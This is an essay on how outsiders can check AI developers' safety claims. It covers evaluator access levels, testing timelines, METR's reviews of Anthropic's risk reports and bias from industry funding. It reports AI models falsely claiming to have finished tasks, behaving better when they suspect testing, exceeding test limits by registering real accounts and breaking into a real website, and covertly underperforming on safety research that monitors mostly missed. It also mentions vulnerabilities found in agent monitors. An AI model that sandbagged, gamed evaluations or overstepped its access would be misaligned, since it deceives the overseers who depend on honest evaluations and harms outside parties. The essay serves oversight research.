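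Companies that made genetically engineered seed sold it to farmers but forbade research on it. AI developers sell a model's answers and usually keep the model on their own computers, where they can change or withdraw it.

### The licence on the seed bag

More than half the corn that US farmers planted in 2008 contained a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a toxin against certain insects. Buyers of transgenic seed, meaning seed with genes from another organism, had to sign an agreement set out on a tag on every bag. One term prohibited them from using the seed for research.

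Until then, a public scientist in the United States could buy and test any seed, pesticide or fertiliser on the market, as Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010) point out in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed*. Now an entomologist who wanted to plant a few rows of corn and count the surviving rootworms needed the company's permission, even if the farmer next door was growing hundreds of acres of the same corn.

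In February 2009, 24 corn-insect scientists from public institutions in 17 states complained to EPA, which regulates crops that produce their own insecticide. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They kept their names out of the public file because virtually all of them needed the industry's cooperation for their work. (GRAIN's *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research* reproduces a version with 26 signatories.)

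One signatory who did speak openly, Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota, said that a company that controls the published research "can reduce the potential negatives" that come out of it, according to a news report the Cornucopia Institute reposted as *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*. The scientists said companies sometimes refused permission or insisted on reviewing findings before publication. Their complaint is more credible because they did not oppose the technology.

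The licence also restricted studies that companies allowed. To compare several companies' seeds, a university had to negotiate with each of them, and any company could withdraw its product if the results looked unfavourable. A scientist who found something unexpected had to ask permission again before following it up. Research on how much toxin different parts of the plant contained, or on harmless insects that ate it, was especially vulnerable.

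EPA relied on panels of independent experts to interpret the evidence, but it disqualified many of the most experienced scientists because it treated their agreements with seed companies as ties to industry. The companies' permission system thus kept people who knew the insects well from advising EPA.

Sappington and colleagues were among the scientists affected, and they give no count of the studies that companies blocked. They accept that seed companies had secrets to protect and that campaigners were ready to exploit badly designed studies. But a company can stop rivals from copying its seed and still let entomologists study the seed's effects on insects.

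### What the seed companies conceded

In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association invited company representatives and corn entomologists to a meeting in Ames, Iowa. They drafted principles, which the association approved that September. Under these principles, a university could sign a multi-year agreement with each company, and its scientists could then do most kinds of research without asking permission for each study. The principles allowed them to compare yields, feed the crop to animals, and study its effects on pests and the environment. They did not address breeding from the seed, reverse engineering it, or developing ways to detect the patented traits.

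The companies refused to remove the research ban from the bag tag, so scientists still depended on their universities' agreements. Antitrust law prevented the association from making its members adopt the principles, and one company that refused could spoil a comparison of all the products on the market.

Companies also disagreed about what the wording allowed. Two large companies said informally that it let scientists breed insects resistant to the toxin, while two others said it did not. Researchers use such insects to study how pests might overcome the crop, one of the questions EPA needed answered. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010) reported the following May that companies had made concessions but were still reluctant to allow independent studies.

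### What it takes to repeat an AI finding

Suppose the imaginary AI developer reports that its new model falsely claimed to have finished a programming task in 12 of 4,000 trials, and a university group wants to check this. The developer may have tested a checkpoint from three weeks before the release and then trained the model further. If the group finds no false claims in the released model, the first result may have been wrong, or the further training may have fixed the problem. The group can't tell which without the original checkpoint.

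A group repeating a developer's test also needs the same settings, including the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and the sampling parameters, which control how much chance affects its choice of words. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an unchanged model can perform very differently when testers change its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. A group that gets a different rate with different scaffolding has learned little about whether the developer was right.

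If the developer does not share its prompts, the group must write its own. New prompts are a useful test of whether the behaviour appears more widely, but failing to find it would not refute the original result. The developer may have a good reason to keep the prompts private, since later models could learn them from published data.

Test results can mislead whether a model's safeguards are on or off. If the released model refuses a dangerous request, the group knows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have carried out the request. A test with the safeguards off may reveal that ability, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary customer would receive.

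Anthropic's system card includes results from two outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that illustrate the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that the model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw such remarks at a high rate. The results may be compatible, because the testers used different tasks and may have had different checkpoints, but a reader can't tell which difference explains the gap.

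The group then needs permission to publish, at least if it has special access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who must submit their work for OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. The company also treats the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, along with anything the testers discover by using it.

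OpenAI says it checks testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. It links to three reports that testers published after such a review, but outsiders cannot know whether other reports were reviewed but not published. METR (2026), an evaluator that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It is not obvious why a check for trade secrets would need approval from communications staff.

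Even a group that has everything it needs to repeat a test can lose access to the model. When a developer retires a model, nobody else can test it again unless the developer keeps it available to researchers. If the developer updates a model without changing its name, a repeated test that gives a different result may reflect the update or a mistake in the first study. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

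Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer uses only internally. A tester with special access might repeat a finding, but under the terms OpenAI published, the model's outputs would stay confidential until the model was released. One excerpt of those terms ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Everyone else would know only what the company had reported.

### Why rare behaviour needs 30,000 trials

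Some of the most worrying behaviour may also be rare. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in 10,000 trials, on average. If the trials are independent, the chance that a tester sees no sabotage in n trials is 0.9999^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it must be no more than 5%:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So the tester needs about 30,000 trials, or roughly three divided by the rate. By the same approximation, 1,000 trials would be enough for the false claims in the earlier example, but they would miss the one-in-10,000 sabotage about 90% of the time. A group that ran only 1,000 trials and saw no sabotage would have no grounds for disputing the developer's figure.

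Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the model would sabotage about 1,000 tasks a day if customers gave it ten million.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 by re-running 9,000 requests that its staff had made to its coding tool, and found no sabotage. If the true rate of sabotage were one in 10,000 requests, a test of that size would still find nothing 41% of the time. But the result makes rates above about one in 3,000 unlikely, provided Anthropic's check could detect sabotage. An outside group would have trouble repeating the test, because the requests came from work on the company's internal code.

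Seeing a behaviour once doesn't establish how often it happens. A tester who saw three cases in 30,000 trials could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was between about one in 48,000 and one in 3,400. Those trials would also take twelve and a half days of continuous running if each was an hour-long programming task and the developer let the tester run 100 at once.

The calculation assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed the parts of that reasoning where o3 considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Extra trials cannot correct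 this error, because the model may behave just as well in the 30,000th test as in the first. The researchers could measure the effect only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels.

| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Question the model and read its reasoning; test earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch filters off | An outline of the training data, a description of the safeguards, and statements about internal test results |
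| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model on new data, change its sampling settings and see the probabilities it assigns to words | Also the methods behind internal tests and some non-public settings |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data |

Grey-box access can reduce the number of trials a tester needs. A tester who sees the probability of each word can sometimes estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers and is much harder for sabotage that a model carries out over an hour of programming.

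White-box access, which lets researchers examine a model's internals, might show that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found internal signs of this in 6.5% of cases with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the model said it suspected a test in only 0.8%. A laboratory that can only question the model and read its answers could check the 0.8% figure but not the 6.5%.

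Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already offer AL2. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the same access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and so has an interest in wider access, but the rule is sensible because the company would have to justify each difference.

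The EU may give its own officials more access. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, commented on draft rules that would let the European Commission obtain a model's weights and any access that the developer's employees have. That would allow a regulator to repeat a company's test, but would not by itself let a university do so.

### Three days to test a model

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers who sign it that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also states that testers often need at least that long for a substantially new system.

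Testers have usually had less. These examples come mainly from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model and advises readers to check the original documents.

| Model and release date | Tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
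| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't publish testing times, so the list may not be typical of the industry. GPT-5 came closest to the European standard, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release.

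A developer may have reasons other than concealment for giving testers a short window. A company that has finished a model loses money while it waits, and testers who start earlier may get a checkpoint that differs more from the final product. But three days leave little time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6, but warned that the model might do it extremely rarely or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

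Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of the same model. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time.

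Anthropic printed Apollo's statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Both organisations deserve credit for saying so plainly. Readers would have come away with a more favourable impression if the system card had only named Apollo among the testers.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Once a developer releases a model, researchers can test it as ordinary customers, without a contract that lets the company approve their findings. They still have to accept its terms of service, which commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards. A researcher may need to do that to find out whether the safeguards work. The company may not be able to tell her from a criminal, and could close her account a few hundred queries into the 30,000 she needs.

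In its simplest form, a safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over safety work done in good faith and under agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that called for such protection. Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to provide it, but only for people who follow established good practice, and they want anyone harmed by the research to still be able to claim compensation.

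A legal safe harbour would be more reliable than a company's promise, which the company could withdraw after an embarrassing finding. Either would do for AI researchers roughly what the entomologists wanted from a change to the bag tag. But a safe harbour protects only people who already have a model to test. It would not give researchers access to a retired checkpoint or to a model that the developer uses only internally.

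### The security case for withholding a model

A thief who copies a corn variety mainly harms the company that bred it, but one who copies a powerful AI model could use it to attack other people. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the ways outside testing could help such a thief. A tester might steal the model, leak something by accident, lose a password to a hacker, or keep access after the work ends. Google supported the project, but Charnock and colleagues, who want wider access, describe similar dangers. They point out that the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal parts of a model's design, and that a malicious tester could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

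Tests can also do harm when everyone involved is honest. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had exceeded the intended limits in two outside evaluations. In one, UK AISI had given models internet access so they could download hacking tools for use on a simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol used the access to register accounts with real outside services, among other things. In the other, the testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

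OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, how testers should isolate and monitor models, and when they should stop. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks later, announced stricter isolation and monitoring for the company's own research and evaluations but set no rules for outside testers. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, which suggests that a similar requirement could be expensive for a small evaluator.

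Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models for security reasons. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The restriction is a reasonable precaution if the model could help criminals break into computers, but it also lets Anthropic choose who can examine the model without Fable's safeguards. If Anthropic turned down a critical researcher, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it feared a leak or a bad result.

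### Secure access

Several proposals would let outsiders examine a model without receiving a copy of it. In the simplest, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the tester sends instructions that return only the measurements she needs. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester does, and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents. Brundage and colleagues would show the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on the company's premises. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, read the full one.

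A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof may eventually help too. With it, a developer could show that a published result came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. This would help a group confirm it has the right checkpoint. But such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on very large models.

These measures address most of the concern about theft, but the developer still decides who gets an account, how long it lasts and whether the findings are published. A security rule could limit what a tester publishes about an unrepaired flaw without giving the company approval over the whole report. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, which is better than the contract terms OpenAI has published.

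### What open-weight models can stand in for

Researchers can avoid most of these obstacles by studying open-weight models. Anyone can keep an exact copy, inspect its internal calculations, run as many trials as their hardware allows and publish without the developer's approval. White-box tests on such models have uncovered harmful behaviour and weaknesses, so outsiders can use the models to check whether a testing method works and whether a certain kind of misbehaviour occurs in language models at all.

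Researchers can't learn from an open-weight model how often a particular closed model misbehaves, because the two were trained differently and may have different safeguards. Failing to find a problem in the open model is especially weak evidence about the closed one if the closed one is more capable. An entomologist limited to unrestricted varieties of corn would have faced the same problem, since she could have learned about rootworms but not how much toxin was in the seed farmers were buying.

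Having the weights may not be enough to repeat a finding, either. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained copies to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead. It changed the experiment in response to some of their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The reviewers could find mistakes in the method, but they did not produce a second set of results. Another group with enough computing power could still repeat the experiment, because OpenAI cannot take back the weights.

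## AI developers' own risk evaluations and the outsiders who check them

Outsiders who cannot repeat a developer's tests can ask to see its evidence and judge whether its conclusions follow. METR, a non-profit that also tests models before release, has done this for Anthropic since 2025. It reads fuller versions of Anthropic's public reports on the dangers of its models and publishes its opinion of them. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

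### How a developer writes a risk report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company writes and can revise, sets the rules for its risk reports. The policy also sets thresholds for dangers such as models that automate AI research. Anthropic's staff choose and run the tests and collect other evidence, including surveys of their colleagues. They use this evidence to argue in the report that a risk is "low" or "very low", and the company decides how much of the argument to publish.

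Anthropic's risk reports appear every three to six months, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has said it will "work towards a practice of" getting outsiders to review them in public, which is weaker than promising to do so every time.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, the company had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. It had also changed its rules on redaction and on who reviews the reports. DuPont, by contrast, had to apply EPA's definition of substantial risk.

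A developer may have good reasons to revise its tests and thresholds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, notes that Anthropic's models had saturated its best tests of automated research, scoring so highly that the tests could no longer measure their capabilities. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with less confidence.

### The pilot review of 2025

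On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen and argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 often failed at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

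According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide relevant abilities and that METR had received all the essential information. It then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one by the time it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

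Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but if training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

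METR improved the evidence by asking the question, but it relied on Anthropic's staff to find the answer. It could not directly verify other information, such as the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into each new model.

METR also compared the redacted report with the original. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how the models differ from one another, and it marked each redaction. It said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR thought the redactions were small and struck a reasonable balance.

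The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. An earlier version of the review had raised 23 issues, six of them significant. Anthropic corrected many of these before the final version, which raised 12, three of them significant.

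### A missing answer counted as a negative

METR was more critical of Anthropic's next argument about automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model.

In a review published on 8 May, METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which may have been a clerical error and would hardly have mattered in a large survey. But readers who saw only the published summary were unlikely to notice it.

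METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, suggested that the model could not do so.

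This extra evidence was available because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 three months earlier.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote a second version of its review but recommended that readers use the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The company had instead summarised unpublished results from internal tests, monitoring and surveys. Unlike a blacked-out line, a summary can leave out information without showing readers that anything is missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

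### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

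According to Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. Under the same terms, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

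METR had less access for a review it published five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. METR wrote it under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's most extensive study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but did accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for model use, and used most of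 them to analyse data.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
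| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would have made almost two years of its former progress in one year. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later gains. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that not everyone on METR's team agreed on the overall judgment.

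METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR treated its 80% estimate as very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, employees thought their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

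These figures depended on models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could have concluded there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less likely. Anthropic supplied those scores, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR could check Anthropic's analysis, but it did not produce its own measurements.

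Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the published version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News articles such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim. METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

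METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't a plain falsehood like the cigarette companies' denials. But it left out the company's own doubt about the estimate, which was too uncertain for anyone to be confident that the true figure was below two.

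The difference mattered because Anthropic had set one of its thresholds at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule in force since July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

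METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, along with the acceleration study. It agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. That was a reasonable reading, but the study did not establish it. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger.

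Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had written in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

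### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

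Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents. That went beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October, perhaps because the work began two months before the announcement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to make faster progress. This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its rate of progress, publishing it might speed up the whole industry, including companies that take fewer precautions.

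But the same reasoning would justify more secrecy as the danger grows, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is also likely to be the most useful to a competitor. Anthropic benefits commercially from keeping that evidence secret, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. EPA can reject a chemical company's secrecy claim, but METR could only tell readers that Anthropic had removed something important.

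The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Disagreement among those who have seen the evidence is a reason to let more people examine it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators simply to verify companies' claims, because nobody has settled how to measure the danger. An accountant can apply an established standard to a company's private books, but METR had to decide both what counted as good evidence and whether Anthropic had it.

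Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as the price of getting a report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

### What a reviewer has to take on trust

Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily. It could decline individual requests during the eleven weeks, and it can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR is fairly well placed to meet that standard. It reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models, and it uses tokens that several developers have provided for its research and engineering. METR could therefore lose some of its resources after a harsh review, even though no company pays it a fee.

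A reviewer who works from a company's documents must also trust that the company has not left out anything important. METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. More interviews would help, because a manager who wanted to deceive METR would need more people to keep the secret, although employees who feared for their jobs might still keep it.

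Reviewers rely less on a company's word when they can run their own tests. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. A company might not know about such weaknesses, so even an honest risk report could omit them.

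The terms were different again in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about the control of AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the claim is specific enough that a later leak or lawsuit could prove it wrong.

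Developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* refers to a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. On 4 November 2026, the day before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI released *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this.

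These disclosures are good evidence that developers do not hide every bad result. They can't show how many remain unpublished, because outsiders do not know the total. OpenAI's finding also raises a problem for developers that want to report honestly. Developers increasingly use their own models for safety research, and a model that quietly does this work badly could weaken a risk report without any employee intending it. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

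## Company funding of academic AI research

Unlike METR, many university researchers who study AI have taken company grants, fellowships or salaries, which might make them reluctant to criticise the companies. But a company can bias a whole field without changing any scientist's mind, by funding more work from scientists whose methods already produce results it likes (Holman and Bruner, 2017, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*).

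### How honest studies can add up to a biased field

Their historical case is about drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, many doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

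Drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. Morganroth had favoured it before he worked with the companies, and their money helped him publish a great deal and gain influence. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Winkle had also received company money at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts when he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests. Other researchers could see that an unwelcome finding might lose them their funding, so the case probably involved some pressure as well as selection.

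The same thing could happen in AI research. Suppose ten university groups each run 100 tests a year to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Five groups ask it single questions and find dangerous advice in 2% of tests. The other five hold long conversations with it, as real patients might, and find dangerous advice in 10%.

The chatbot's developer then pays the single-question groups to run 400 tests each. New researchers tend to train in the busiest groups and copy their methods, so after some years eight groups ask single questions, all with company money, and only two hold long conversations. Finally, a public agency rewards productivity by giving the eight busiest groups enough money to double their output.

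| Stage | Single-question tests | Long-conversation tests | Dangerous advice across all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 500 | 500 | 6.0% |
| Company funds five groups | 2,000 | 500 | 3.6% |
| New researchers copy the busiest groups | 3,200 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Public agency rewards productivity | 6,400 | 200 | 2.2% |

Every group reported its results accurately, and the company never asked anyone to change a method. A careful reader would notice that the two methods give different results and would not just average them. But she might well trust the method that most experts used, as many cardiologists did.

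Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a computer simulation of 20 scientists who had to choose between a drug and no treatment. Patients did better without the drug, with a success rate of 50% against 45%, but each scientist's methods made the drug look somewhat better or worse than it was. The scientists updated their beliefs rationally, and receiving money did not affect their judgment. Even modest company funding for scientists whose methods made the drug look better made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer. If everyone used the same methods, the company could not favor some scientists over others, and its money made no difference.

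Public grants for the most productive scientists made the bias worse, because company money had helped many of them become productive. But grants improved the group's accuracy when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging productivity.

In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that a real company could not know in advance which scientists' methods would favour it. In their own simulation, the company had to learn this from results, but it still moved the group towards the wrong conclusion. Awarding public grants at random counteracted the effect. They also doubt that an agency could reliably ignore company-funded work, since scientists often fail to disclose who paid for it. Simulations like these show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is.

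### Selective publishing, study design and distraction

Companies can also bias the evidence through their own research and collaborations with universities. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples from social media, where companies control the data much as AI developers control their models.

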